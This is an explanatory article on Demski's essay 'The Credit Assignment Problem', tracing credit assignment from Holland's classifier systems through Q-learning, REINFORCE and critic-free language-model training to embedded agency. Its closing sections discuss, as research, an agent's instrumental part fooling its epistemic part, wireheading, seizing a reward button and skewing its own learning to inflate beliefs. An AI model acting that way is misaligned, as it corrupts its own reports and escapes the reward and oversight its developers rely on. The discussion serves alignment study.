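# Abram Demski's essay "The Credit Assignment Problem" and embedded agency

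## What is the credit assignment problem, and what did the essay set out to explain?

*The Credit Assignment Problem* is an essay by Abram Demski on how a learner can turn feedback into a better strategy. Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, published it on 8 November 2019 on the forum LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. It is the fifth of six posts in *Partial Agency*, a sequence that tries to break down the concept of agency and ran from 27 September 2019 to 14 February 2020.

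Demski says in the first line that the essay is "eventually about partial agency", meaning the pursuit of a goal through only some of the available channels of influence. The first half approaches this idea through credit assignment, an old problem in machine learning. The second half, which Demski calls intuitive and conjectural, gives reasons to suspect that learning tends to produce partial agents.

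### A strategy with many parts

Demski defines credit assignment as the problem of how to use feedback to adjust a strategy. Someone is using the strategy to do a task, and it breaks into interacting pieces, such as a set of rules, a staff of people or a neural network. They receive feedback on how well they are doing, perhaps as money or as a reward signal.

Demski deliberately defines the problem so broadly that it turns up almost everywhere. Voters who judge a politician on past performance are assigning credit, and so is a Bayesian reasoner who shifts belief towards the hypotheses that predicted well.

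The credit assignment problem got its name long before Demski's essay, in a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. A chess program makes a vast number of internal decisions during a game, which ends in a win or a loss. To improve, the program has to work out which of those decisions deserve credit for the result. Minsky considered splitting the credit evenly, a millionth each for a million decisions, and concluded that this works only when the decisions hardly depend on one another.

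Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace current definitions back to Minsky's question. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards.) They find that researchers agree on an informal notion of credit but have not settled on a mathematical one. They also distinguish temporal credit assignment, identifying which action in a sequence mattered, from structural credit assignment, identifying which parameter inside a network mattered. Demski's definition covers both, and the two turned out to need different inventions.

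### Holland's economy of rules

Demski's historical example is the learning classifier system, which John Holland began to develop in the 1970s. Holland had recently invented genetic algorithms, which search for good solutions by copying, mixing and mutating the better candidates. A classifier system applies the same idea to thinking. It consists of many small if-then rules, each with a number called its strength, which serves as its money. When several rules match the current situation, each bids a fixed fraction of its strength for the right to fire.

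The bucket-brigade algorithm governs where the money goes. A rule that fires pays its bid to the rule that fired just before it, and the last rule in the chain collects the reward from outside. Grefenstette (1988), in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms*, analysed a simplified version in which one rule fires at each step. Write *b* for the fraction that every rule bids, *S* for a rule's strength and *S′* for the strength of the rule that fires next. Then

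new *S* = *S* − *bS* + *bS′*

For the last rule in the chain, the outside reward takes the place of *S′*.

Suppose that rules A, B and C always fire in that order, that each starts with a strength of 100, that *b* is 0.1, and that the outside reward is 500. On the first run, each rule gives up 10. A gets 10 back from B, and B gets 10 back from C, so neither gains. C receives 50 from outside and rises to 140. On the second run, C is stronger and bids 14, so B gives up 10, receives 14 and rises to 104. A first gains on the third run, when it gives up 10 and receives 10.4.

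| After run | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 10 | 128 | 206 | 361 |
| 50 | 455 | 486 | 498 |

Credit moves back one link per run. Grefenstette proved that if the reward stays constant, all the rules in a chain settle at the same strength. In this example they settle at 500, where every rule gives up 50 and receives 50. The scheme was attractive because no rule needs information about the whole chain.

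Its weakness, according to Demski, was parasites, which are rules that gain strength by activating useful rules while contributing nothing themselves. Rule R4 in one of Grefenstette's test problems fits this description. In that problem, rule R6 wins a reward of 1,000 when it fires in one position. Another path through the game reaches a fork, where rule R5 leads to a sure reward of 300 and R4 leads to a position where R6 also fires, but loses the game and earns nothing. R4 therefore never brings in any outside reward, but it receives R6's bid every time, and R6 can keep bidding because its reward in the other position restores its strength. After 1,000 games, R4 had a strength of 644 and R5 only 300, and the system still chose the losing path more often than the sure reward. It earned an average of 526 per game, out of a possible 650.

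Grefenstette tried a cruder method, profit-sharing, on the same problem. It waits until the end of a game and then gives every rule that fired a share of the final reward. R4's strength fell to 4 and the average reward rose to 628. But profit-sharing works only if somebody can say where a game begins and ends. Such a self-contained stretch of experience is usually called an episode, and much of Demski's later argument depends on this concept.

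In *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, Baum and Durdanovic (2000) blamed the failures of Holland's economy on weak property rights. In Holland's full design, many rules act at once and usually share any reward, so a rule can profit by being active when a reward arrives, even if its action does harm. In their system, Hayek, small programs bid at auction for sole control of the world. The winner pays the previous owner, acts, and keeps any reward plus the next owner's payment. Hayek learned to solve almost all random block-stacking problems with goal stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed eight at most. When Baum and Durdanovic instead picked the auction winner by a lottery weighted by the bids, no run got beyond six blocks.

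That result complicates Demski's short history a little. Parasites seem to be a fault in Holland's payment rules more than in the idea of an internal market. Hayek's programs also compute a new bid from each state of the world, whereas R6 had the same strength in winning and losing positions.

### Single rules or whole rule sets

Demski relates that the difficulty of assigning credit split the field. Holland's approach, which credits individual rules, became known as the Michigan style. Kenneth De Jong and a researcher named Smith founded the Pittsburgh style, which evaluates a whole set of rules together. Smith's program LS-1 kept a population of complete rule lists, tested each list on several tasks, and gave it a single score. It then made more copies of the high-scoring lists and mixed pairs of lists by swapping segments between them. Demski likens the Michigan style to a firm that promotes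 and fires individual employees, and the Pittsburgh style to customers who take their business from one corporation to another.

The dates fit this story only loosely. LS-1 appeared in 1980, two years before the earliest bucket-brigade system that Grefenstette lists, so parasites probably did not cause the split by themselves. In 1988, Grefenstette described the debate as active and thought that each style solved a different level of the problem.

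Grefenstette also tested both styles on one task, a grid of 288 states that took eight moves to cross, with rewards from 0 to 1,000 on the far side. Random moves earned 250 on average. A classifier system earned 468 with the bucket-brigade and 632 with profit-sharing, while a system in the style of LS-1 earned 724. A hybrid that scored whole lists and also kept track of single rules earned 943. These are averages over five runs, and Grefenstette warned that the classifier systems depended on many settings that researchers had little experience in tuning. The task also suited scoring whole lists because the program could start again as often as needed. Each run scored 2,500 rule lists on 20 fresh tasks apiece.

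A learner in the world often lacks this freedom, and Demski's essay rests on the resulting distinction between offline and online learning. In offline learning, the learner can hold a strategy fixed, add up all the reward it earns, and compare the total with that of another strategy, so it has a function to optimise. In online learning, the learner acts and receives rewards in one continuing stream, with no resets. The decisive action may come at step 12 and its payoff at step 32, with nothing to show the learner that the two are connected. Holland had wanted online learning, which the Pittsburgh researchers gave up.

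### Backpropagation and Q-learning

Demski argues that two inventions made the old dispute obsolete. One was backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, which solved the problem of passing credit back along a chain. It computes how much a small change in each part of the network would alter the overall error.

A chain that multiplies its input by 1, then 2, then 3 turns an input of 1 into 6. If the target is 10 and the error is half the squared distance from it, the slope of the error with respect to the output is 6 − 10 = −4. The slope for each multiplier is −4 times the product of the other two, which is −24 for the first, −12 for the second and −8 for the third. A small increase in any of them would reduce the error, and an increase in the first would reduce it most. Backpropagation calculates each part's own effect in this way, whereas the bucket-brigade drives every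 rule in a chain towards the same strength. For this reason, Demski calls backpropagation the correct version of what the bucket-brigade was meant to do.

But backpropagation needs an error function to begin with, and an online learner has none. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, supplies a substitute. For every pair of a state *s* and an action *a*, the learner keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward, with later rewards usually counting for less. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards a new target:

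new Q(*s*, *a*) = Q(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ · max Q(*s′*, *a′*) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s′* is the state that followed, the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there, α sets the size of the update, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The learner can learn something about step 12 before it reaches step 32, because over many visits information about later rewards passes back through the estimates for the steps in between.

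The formula closely resembles the bucket-brigade's. Grefenstette had already noticed that the bucket-brigade is related to temporal-difference methods, the family that includes Q-learning. The important difference is that Q-learning assigns a value to an action in a particular state, so R6's move would have a high value in the winning position and a value near zero in the losing one, and R4 would receive almost no credit. The learner must be able to tell the two positions apart, and Demski notes that Q-learning assumes a fully observable state.

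The Michigan and Pittsburgh camps had been arguing about two questions at once, whether credit goes to the parts of a strategy (local) or to the whole (global), and whether learning happens online or offline. These choices can be made separately, though they seemed linked because Michigan was local and online while Pittsburgh was global and offline. A neural network that trains by backpropagation on a fixed set of examples assigns credit locally and learns offline. Q-learning also assigns credit locally, to single actions, but can learn online.

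### Selection and control

Demski had drawn a closely related distinction by June 2019 in *Selection vs Control*, which the sequence lists as background reading. A selection process, such as the standard search algorithm simulated annealing, can try any candidate, get feedback on its quality, and move on to the next. Only the final choice counts. A control process gets one run. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which follows a single path through the air, so every correction matters. An observer has to reason about counterfactuals to discuss the other paths it might have taken.

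Selection resembles offline learning and control resembles online learning, but Demski does not equate them. Evolution by natural selection is a form of selection, but it looks more like an online process than an offline one. A single system can also use both selection and control. A chess program is a controller in the game it is playing, and it chooses each move by selecting among the many it examines.

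The distinction matters because Demski wanted to understand how an agent can exist inside the world. An embedded agent is part of the world it reasons about and acts on. It cannot rerun that world to compare strategies, so it has to learn online and act as a controller.

### Reception and revision

A LessWrong curator added the essay to the site's curated list, praising credit assignment as a useful abstraction but warning that the essay's many advanced concepts might put readers off. The essay then entered the LessWrong 2019 Review, in which users reviewed and voted on the year's posts ahead of a planned book. In that review, the curator wrote that the earlier praise still held.

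Demski was less satisfied with the essay. The opening seemed to have earned the nomination, but Demski had written it quickly on the way to the main point, the gradient gap. This is Demski's name for the difference between prediction, where feedback shows how to improve, and action, where it does not. Demski thought a version for the book would have needed significant rewriting and a fuller discussion of credit assignment algorithms. In a reply to another reader, Demski said the idea of building the essay around credit assignment had come very late in the writing.

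Demski revised the essay after posting it in November 2019. Readers had objected that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a learner's behaviour directly from the rewards it receives, seemed to need none of the predictions or assumptions that Demski considered unavoidable. Demski added a section on these methods and reworked the central claims. One reader's comment preserves some of the older wording, which based the argument on a single difficulty. A learner sees the result only of the action it took, so it cannot tell whether another would have been better. The current version adds a second difficulty, knowing which action to blame, and in it Demski acknowledges that policy-gradient methods ease both, though with drawbacks.

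## Does learning to act require a model?

Demski's central argument starts from a difference between forecasting and acting. A forecaster who gave rain a 30% chance and then sees it rain knows which forecast to adjust and in which direction. A neural network likewise moves its output towards what happened. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes predictive learning as getting its gradients "for free", where a gradient is any direction of change that is more likely than not to be an improvement.

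An actor that receives a reward of 10 may not know which past action earned it. It also can't tell whether 10 is good or bad, because it hasn't seen what any other action would have earned. This problem is called the gradient gap. Demski concludes that the actor has to get its gradients from something that already has them, so it learns to predict how much reward to expect and uses those predictions to train its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Demski finds this inelegant because it uses two separate learning processes for what looks like one job.

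The claim depends on a broad use of the word "model". Researchers call a reinforcement learning method model-free if it does not learn to predict what the environment will do. But for Demski, a model is any learned prediction or built-in assumption that links actions to rewards. Managers use such a model when they blame a fall in profit on poor product quality, or when they blame it on a recession and keep their strategy.

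Defining a model this broadly makes the claim easier to defend but less informative, because hardly anyone expects a learner to manage without assumptions. The more important question is whether the learner needs a part that learns to predict. Demski found both kinds of model in his survey of model-free methods.

### Simulators, episodes and direct policy search

Many model-free programs train in a simulator, where they can run a policy thousands of times and average the results. The learning algorithm needs no model of the environment because the programmers have already supplied one. Demski calls this "100% cheating" for the purposes of the essay.

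Most of these programs also divide experience into episodes, such as single games of chess, and credit the rewards in a game only to actions in that game. This is a strong assumption about which actions can affect which rewards, and an animal cannot divide its life into such episodes. Demski adds that even a whole lifetime is not an episode for evolution. Counting offspring would miss the contribution of parents and grandparents who have fewer descendants but help them to thrive.

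Demski then turned to theory, where the standard for an ideal learner is AIXI. This is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent that considers every computable environment and plans accordingly, and no computer could run it. In *Optimal Direct Policy Search* (2011), Glasmachers and Schmidhuber tried to provide a model-free counterpart, an algorithm that makes no predictions about the environment. It works through the computable policies, tries each for longer and longer, and spends a growing share of its time on whichever has done best.

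Demski calls this "incredibly dumb" compared with AIXI and argues that it works only in an ergodic environment, one that keeps returning to the same situations whatever the learner does. In such an environment, the effects of an old policy fade, so a long enough trial of a new one is almost a fresh start. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, describe the assumption more narrowly, as episodes of bounded length. Under either description, the method can't handle a policy that does lasting damage, such as burning the house down, because the damage spoils the trials of every later policy.

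### A learner that undoes its changes

Demski preferred another of Schmidhuber's designs, from *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, in which the policy itself decides when to run an evaluation. The learner compares its average reward under the latest changes with its lifetime average, and if the recent average is lower, it restores the earlier policy. Demski compares this to a person who responds to a rough period by getting amnesia.

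The design needs neither episodes nor an ergodic environment. Good policies only have to earn rewards reliably enough to survive their evaluations. But Demski found that simply subtracting the time *t* from every reward breaks the design. This lowers every policy's reward by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. Suppose that the learner earns 5 per step before the subtraction, and that a change at step 11 raises this to 8.

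| Steps | Raw reward per step | Average of *t* | Average reward after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| 11 to 20 | 8 | 15.5 | −7.5 |

At step 20 the lifetime average is −4 and the recent average is −7.5, so the learner undoes a real improvement. The old policy would have averaged −10.5 over the same ten steps, but the learner cannot work that out. It would have kept the change only if the change had raised the raw reward above 15. Demski says AIXI would have no problem.

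### Actor-critic learning

An actor-critic method supplies the missing comparison. The actor is the policy, and the critic learns to estimate total future reward, as Q-learning does. The actor becomes more likely to repeat an action if the estimate rises after it, and less likely if the estimate falls. If the critic had learned the downward trend in the example, it would estimate about −10.5, so −7.5 would count as a success.

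The method does not require episodes, and researchers class it as model-free because no part of it predicts what the learner will observe. Demski replies that the critic is still learning to predict, even if it predicts only one number. A commenter points out that in a fully observable problem, optimal value functions can be used to reconstruct all the dynamics of the environment. A single value function is not always enough, since every value is zero when every reward is zero, whatever the dynamics. Still, a critic and a model of the world are less distinct than the terminology suggests.

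Demski still wanted to know whether there was an "AIXI of model-free learning". Kim and Lee have since developed a theoretical one, called AIQI. For each available action, AIQI predicts its total reward over a fixed number of future steps, using its entire history and a weighted mixture of predictors. It takes the action with the highest prediction, except for a small share of random choices, and never simulates the environment or plans ahead. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, its expected reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible. Their proof doesn't require episodes or ergodicity.

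The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because it compares AIQI with the best policy from wherever its own history has led. If the agent has already done irreversible damage, it is compared only with the best that any policy could do afterward. The proof also assumes that the mixture contains the true predictor, an assumption of the kind Demski hoped to avoid. AIQI is, in effect, a critic that acts on its own forecasts. It is the kind of agent Demski asked for, one without an explicit model of the world, but it also fits the claim that learning to act depends on learning to predict. Kim and Lee do not study universal agents that search directly through policies, which they leave to future work.

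### How REINFORCE manages without a prediction

The serious challenge came from REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that Ronald Williams introduced in 1992. The policy gives each action a probability, which depends on adjustable parameters θ. After taking action *a* and receiving reward *r*, the learner updates them:

new θ = θ + α · *r* · ∇ log π(*a*)

Here π(*a*) is the probability of the action, ∇ log π(*a*) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely, and α is again the size of the step. The learner does not judge whether *r* is good. Demski compares this to a company that earned 100K in a quarter, cannot tell whether its CEO deserves praise or blame, and pays the CEO a fraction of the money anyway.

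This still works when all the rewards are positive, even though bad actions get reinforced too. A small example shows why. Action A gives a reward of 10, action B gives 12, and each has a probability of 0.5. One parameter, a logit, sets the probability of A, and raising it makes A more likely. For policies of this type, *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (Baxter and Bartlett, 2011; first published in 2001) gives the slope of log π as one minus the probability of A when the learner picks A, and minus the probability of A when it picks B. Here the slopes are +0.5 and −0.5. Ignoring the step size, sampling A changes the logit by 10 × 0.5 = +5, and sampling B changes it by 12 × (−0.5) = −6.

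| | Push on the logit | Push after subtracting 11 from the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, reward 10 | +5 | −0.5 |
| B, reward 12 | −6 | −0.5 |
| Average | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 5.5 | 0 |

The average push is exactly right. If *p* is the probability of A, the expected reward is 10*p* + 12(1 − *p*), and its slope with respect to the logit is −2*p*(1 − *p*), which is −0.5 when *p* is 0.5. The learner drifts towards B because B's pushes are slightly larger. But half the samples push the wrong way, and the noise is eleven times as large as the signal. The learner would need 484 samples to reduce the standard error of its average to 0.25, half the signal.

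Now suppose that a critic has learned to expect a reward of 11. If the learner subtracts this baseline from each reward before it updates, every sample gives −0.5 and the noise disappears. The average is the same whatever number the learner subtracts, because the slopes of +0.5 and −0.5 cancel. The prediction therefore only removes noise from a signal the learner already had, which counts against Demski's claim that an actor has to get its gradients from a predictor.

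The example has only one action per reward, so it doesn't show which action to credit when there are several. REINFORCE handles that case just as crudely, crediting each reward to all the actions that came before it. The updates to irrelevant actions cancel out over time but add more noise. The method does assume that actions never affect earlier rewards, which Demski readily accepted.

### Shah's objection and Demski's concession

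In the comments, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that REINFORCE is "one-level learning", with no separate predictor, and that adding a critic only reduces the number of samples it needs. Demski at first disagreed. He quoted Sutton and Barto's textbook, which defines REINFORCE only for episodes because the learner must wait until the end to add up the rewards, and so would never learn from an episode that didn't end.

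Shah then suggested a version without episodes, in which every reward reinforces all past actions, with less weight on older ones. If the weight falls by 10% per step, an action twenty steps before the reward still gets 12% of the full credit. Shah, who claimed only very weak confidence, expected this to work to some extent but doubted that anyone could prove anything interesting about it.

Demski thought the shrinking weights were still a fixed and rather bad model, in which actions matter most to the rewards that follow soonest. A few replies later, Demski changed position, arguing that an unavoidable punishment will discourage whatever the agent happened to do beforehand, but that such mistakes should average out. In the example, if an unrelated disaster takes 100 off both rewards, the pushes become −45 and +44, and their average is still −0.5. Demski now preferred to read the weights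 as a measure of how much the learner cares about distant rewards, which assumes nothing about what causes what. On that reading, REINFORCE "closes the gradient gap". Demski called it "a plausible counterexample", but wondered whether it depended on some property of the environment, such as ergodicity.

Eighteen years earlier, Baxter and Bartlett had proved that a method of this kind can estimate the gradient of long-run reward from one unbroken stream of experience. Their algorithm keeps a running trace of past actions, multiplies it by a factor β at each step, and averages the product of trace and reward. The average converges to an estimate that approaches the true gradient as β approaches 1.

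Demski's suspicion about ergodicity was sound, at least for this proof. Baxter and Bartlett assume that under every setting of the policy, the share of time the system spends in each state over the long run doesn't depend on where it starts. How well the method works depends on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the system's later state. According to the companion paper, *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011), the systematic error is proportional to the mixing time multiplied by 1 − β, while the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − β)². Moving β from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore cuts the error to a tenth and multiplies the variance by a hundred. Demski worries that the real world, even if ergodic, mixes so slowly that the heat death of the universe would come first.

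That worry seems overstated. The theorem gives conditions under which the method succeeds, but it does not show that the method fails without them. A cook can attempt a sauce hundreds of times no matter how long the universe takes to repeat itself, and a learner with a short memory could learn from those attempts. Baxter and Bartlett's formulas also partly support Demski's new reading of the weights. The update improves the discounted reward from the situations the learner currently meets, but it does not account for how changing the policy changes which situations the learner meets.

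### Shapley values and evolution

Another commenter proposed assigning credit by rerunning a group's decision without each member in turn and measuring how much worse the result is. A second reader identified this as the Shapley value, a way of dividing the proceeds of a joint effort. Strictly, the Shapley value averages a member's contribution over every order in which the members could have joined, so for three members it requires the results of all eight possible groups.

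Demski answered that somebody has to know those results. An online learner would need a model to fill them in, just as backpropagation needs an error function. One commenter suggested turning each member's influence up or down slightly instead of removing the member. The commenter later explained that this was a joke, because it leads back to gradient descent.

Demski raised evolution as a counterexample in the essay itself. Natural selection improves policies directly, without a predictor, because each genome's reproductive success is itself the feedback. Programmers cannot simply copy this, because they have to decide which candidates survive, as a breeder does, and so must get their measure of success from somewhere else. An animal cannot learn this way within its own lifetime either, because selection works through the deaths of individuals.

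Shah asked why a good reward function would not fill the breeder's role. Demski replied that evolution gets a separate result for each of many genomes in every generation, whereas a learner gets only one result, for the action it took. A fair comparison would be a learner that could try several actions at each step and get feedback on each. Demski regarded this as access to counterfactuals, which an online learner could get only from a model.

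### Language models without a critic

Developers of language models now train them in much this way. They start with a model that has learned to predict text and then improve it by reinforcement learning, often on problems where a program can check the answer. The older standard algorithm, PPO, uses a critic. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), this is usually a second network about as large as the model itself, which roughly doubles the memory needed and introduces its own errors. A popular replacement, GRPO, does not use a critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

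If two answers out of eight are right and a right answer earns 1, the baseline is 0.25. Each right answer then counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) explains that a baseline is guaranteed to leave the average update unchanged only if it does not depend on the answer being scored. The group average depends slightly on that answer because it includes the answer's own reward. With eight answers, this shrinks the average step by an eighth without changing its direction.

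Credit assignment within an answer is very crude. Jang (2026) writes in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* that a full answer's single score applies equally to every token, the word or piece of a word that the model produces at each step. In the worst case, the variance grows with the square of the answer's length. Scoring each token separately would help, but Jang notes that there is no great way to do it.

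According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), rewarding models such as DeepSeek-R1 for a correct final answer can elicit sophisticated chains of reasoning. *Le Critique* (2026) describes a general shift towards critic-free methods like GRPO. This is strong evidence for Shah's side of the argument, since even very large policies can evidently be trained without a learned critic.

The example with A and B suggests why critics remain useful. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) tested a carefully designed critic on mathematical reasoning, with models of 1.5 billion to 30 billion parameters. It matched or beat a group-based baseline while sampling one answer per prompt. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports using a frozen critic's calibrated estimates as the only reward for further training. This is very close to Demski's picture of a predictor that trains an actor,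 although this critic had first learned from a program that checked answers.

None of these experiments tests the online case that Demski cares about. Each prompt is a self-contained episode, and the trainer can repeat it as often as needed to see what a different answer would earn. The model has also already done an enormous amount of predictive learning. Rewards can favour a right answer only if the model samples one, and without pretraining it would almost never do so on a hard problem. So the results are evidence against the need for a learned critic, but they provide little evidence about whether a learner could do without prediction altogether.

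*From Reasoning to Agentic* argues that credit assignment becomes harder as developers move from single answers to agents that carry out long tasks. Some of those tasks start to resemble Demski's online case, because an agent that has emailed a customer cannot go back and find out how the customer would have responded to other emails.

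## Why would an agent need a protected layer of beliefs?

If learning to act depends on learning to predict, something has to stop the actor from interfering with the predictor. *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes a learner with two levels. The epistemic level learns to predict and is judged only on accuracy. The instrumental level chooses actions and learns from the epistemic level's estimates of how well things are going. Demski calls the epistemic level "incorruptible" because it must never be trained on reward.

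Actor-critic learning shows what would go wrong without a protected layer of beliefs. Suppose an accurate critic rates a kitchen at 10 and a kitchen on fire at 2. If the actor starts a fire, the estimate falls by 8 and the actor becomes less likely to do it again. If the critic were instead trained to give high estimates rather than accurate ones, it would come to rate both kitchens at its maximum. Starting a fire would then leave the estimate unchanged, so the actor would have nothing to learn from.

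In *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes applies the same idea to a human brain. He imagines a brain redesigned so that every bad event adjusts all the connections that led up to it, making similar events less likely. Ned, a man with such a brain, is camping in the outback when he hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. His brain then makes camping less appealing, as the designer intended. But it also makes him less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and less likely to recognise a moving black shape as a spider, because either change would also have spared him the fright.

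In the discussion of *Reward Is Not Enough*, one reader objected that a capable agent would eventually learn from reward to change its behaviour and leave its perceptions alone. Byrnes answered that this fails when the agent's interpretation of the world affects the reward. Ned's error is a version of wireheading, or taking control of one's own reward signal. Wireheading brings a very high reward by definition, so an agent cannot learn from reward that it is bad, and the agent's design has to prevent it. The reader later withdrew most of the objection, though part of it seems right. A spider that Ned fails to see can still bite him, and he would learn from the pain unless his brain could learn to ignore that too.

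Byrnes thinks that real brains have this protection. Low-level sensory processing seems to learn purely by prediction, and the brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate rewards, seem to learn almost nothing. A reader who returned to the essay more than five years later called it prescient, because AI systems now consist of a huge predictive core with a little reinforcement learning on top. These systems only partly match the essay's idea, though, because developers usually apply the reinforcement learning to the same network that learned to predict, so nothing protects its beliefs from the influence of reward.

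### What the protection costs

Demski objects on practical grounds that an agent with limited computing power should concentrate on predicting things that matter. Only the instrumental part of the agent has information about what matters, but letting it influence beliefs risks corrupting them, much as parasites corrupted Holland's economy of rules.

A commenter, almost certainly Byrnes because the comment shares several arguments and a joke with *Reward Is Not Enough*, suggested that brains let the instrumental part influence the predictor while limiting the damage. The instrumental part can choose where to look and what to read. It also has some control over which memories the brain replays and, through the chemical acetylcholine, how strongly the predictor learns from a given moment. But what happened still determines the direction of each correction.

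Letting an agent control even the strength of its learning can be dangerous. Suppose a predictor estimates the chance of an event that happens half the time, and moves its estimate a fraction of the way towards each outcome. If the agent sets that fraction before it sees the outcome, at 0.1 for important cases and 0.01 for trivial ones, the estimate settles around 50% in both. If the agent can set it afterwards, and uses 0.1 for good news and 0.01 for bad, the estimate of good news settles around 91%, even though every correction moved it towards what actually happened. The commenter accepted that a clever and determined enough agent with any influence over its beliefs could corrupt them, and aimed only to make this difficult.

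Demski also had a theoretical complaint, which concerns two idealised agents. AIXI gives each program that could be generating its experience a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length, and discards programs that contradict what it has seen. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward under the remaining programs. Experience changes which programs remain but never the rule for choosing actions.

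Decision theories based on logical induction have the same structure. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and improves those probabilities with further computation. These decision theories add a fixed rule that picks the action with the highest estimated utility.

According to Demski, little can be said for the policies these agents learn except that they are optimal by the agents' own beliefs. That is nearly trivial, since the agents used those beliefs to choose the policies. An agent that wrongly believes a bridge will collapse never crosses it, so it never sees the evidence against its belief, and its policy remains optimal by that belief. It may still predict everything it does observe very well. AIQI, which sometimes acts at random, would eventually cross the bridge and test the belief, but if the belief were correct,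 the bridge would collapse.

Demski hypothesized that this happens because both designs limit learning to beliefs and choose actions with a separate component that does not learn. He wanted a theory in which agents learn to act "in a more fundamental fashion".

### Deriving beliefs from better outcomes

Classical decision theory has a more satisfying account of why an agent should have beliefs. It rests on the complete class theorem, which Demski had described in *Complete Class* (2018) as a "more purely consequentialist foundation" for decision theory. The theorem starts with an agent that has no probabilities and knows only what each option would yield in each possible state of the world. The agent rejects any option that is dominated, meaning that another does at least as well in every state and better in some. Under suitable conditions, every remaining option is the best choice for some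 assignment of probabilities to the states.

Suppose that plan A yields 10 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry, plan B yields the reverse, and plan C yields 4 either way. Tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B gives an expected payoff of 5 whatever the weather, so the coin toss dominates C, and no probability of rain would make C the best choice. If C yielded 6 either way, nothing would dominate it, and it would be the best choice for any probability of rain between 40% and 60%. An agent that picked C would then be acting as if it believed the probability of rain was in that range.

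*On expected utility, part 4* discusses the complete class theorem alongside two other defences of subjective probability, Cox's theorem and Dutch book arguments. Dutch book arguments show that an agent with incoherent probabilities will accept bets that are certain to lose money. Demski prefers the complete class theorem because it derives beliefs from the pursuit of better outcomes. In machine learning, however, the agent seems to need beliefs before it can tell which outcomes are better, so it can't justify those beliefs by their results without relying on them.

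The contrast is less damaging to machine learning than it looks, because the theorem assumes a complete table of payoffs, which an online learner doesn't have. Filling in that table is most of the credit assignment problem. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent's probabilities are accurate, since the agent that picks C might live in a desert.

In a reply to another reader, Demski suggested treating rationality as the process of accepting such improvements, rather than the state an agent reaches when none are left. An agent could then start without a fixed utility function and develop one over time. Demski thought this model was not very interesting in itself and would need generalising, for example to cover how parts of an agent bargain over which improvement to accept.

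### An agent inside its world

The essay never uses the phrase "embedded agency", but its two-level system closely resembles a design that Demski had already helped describe. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares two agents, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and never has to think about his own brain. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and takes only one action at a time, so it is unclear what it means for her action to be better than those she didn't take. Demski and Garrabrant first released this work in 2018 and substantially updated it in August 2020.

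AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei. It considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so its hypotheses can't include itself. Demski and Garrabrant say that under some assumptions it does reasonably well in all computable environments, which is a more generous judgment than the later essay's. They wanted an equally clear theory of agents like Emmy.

Like any online learner, Emmy can't rerun history, so she is exposed to distributional shift, the difference between the situations a system trains on and those it later meets. Demski and Garrabrant point out that she could avoid it only if she had an exact model of the whole relevant future and could run it "over and over during training".

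The same problem affects Emmy's beliefs about actions she doesn't take. Suppose she can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and she knows herself well enough to be certain she will take the $5. The probability that she takes the $10 is then zero, so the usual formula for what would happen if she took it divides zero by zero. If she then assumes the $10 is worthless, she won't take it and may never get the feedback that would correct her. This is a more severe form of the problem Demski describes, that a learner sees only the result of the action it took.

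Emmy's beliefs are also part of her, and she may be able to alter them. Demski and Garrabrant call the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against one another subsystem alignment. They illustrate it with a deliberately crude design in which an epistemic part tries to form accurate beliefs and an instrumental part uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the instrumental part becomes much more capable, it may fool the epistemic part. They conclude that a good design should not depend on its parts being evenly matched. *Embedded Agency* presents this agent as a warning, but in the essay, a year later, Demski feared that something like it was unavoidable.

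A commenter on *Subsystem Alignment*, the web version of that chapter, thought the crude design's bigger flaw was that the epistemic part cannot observe the agent's actions, since watching them would be the easiest way to catch the deception. The commenter was apparently Rohin Shah, who also raised the objection about REINFORCE. Demski made a similar point in the comments on the later essay. In theory, a logical inductor that knows the instrumental part's plans will allow for them, so the instrumental part can't reliably fool it as long as the hardware and inputs remain intact. On this view, the epistemic part needs to observe the instrumental part as much as it needs protection from it.

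*Embedded Agency* also describes a way to remove the motive for deception. An agent that wants its programmers to press a reward button has a reason to seize the button. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that instead uses its current utility function to score the predicted outcome of each plan. A plan to tamper with that function gets a low score because the agent scores it with the untampered version. Similarly, if Ned cared whether there were spiders in his tent rather than whether he saw any, he would gain nothing by becoming blind to them.

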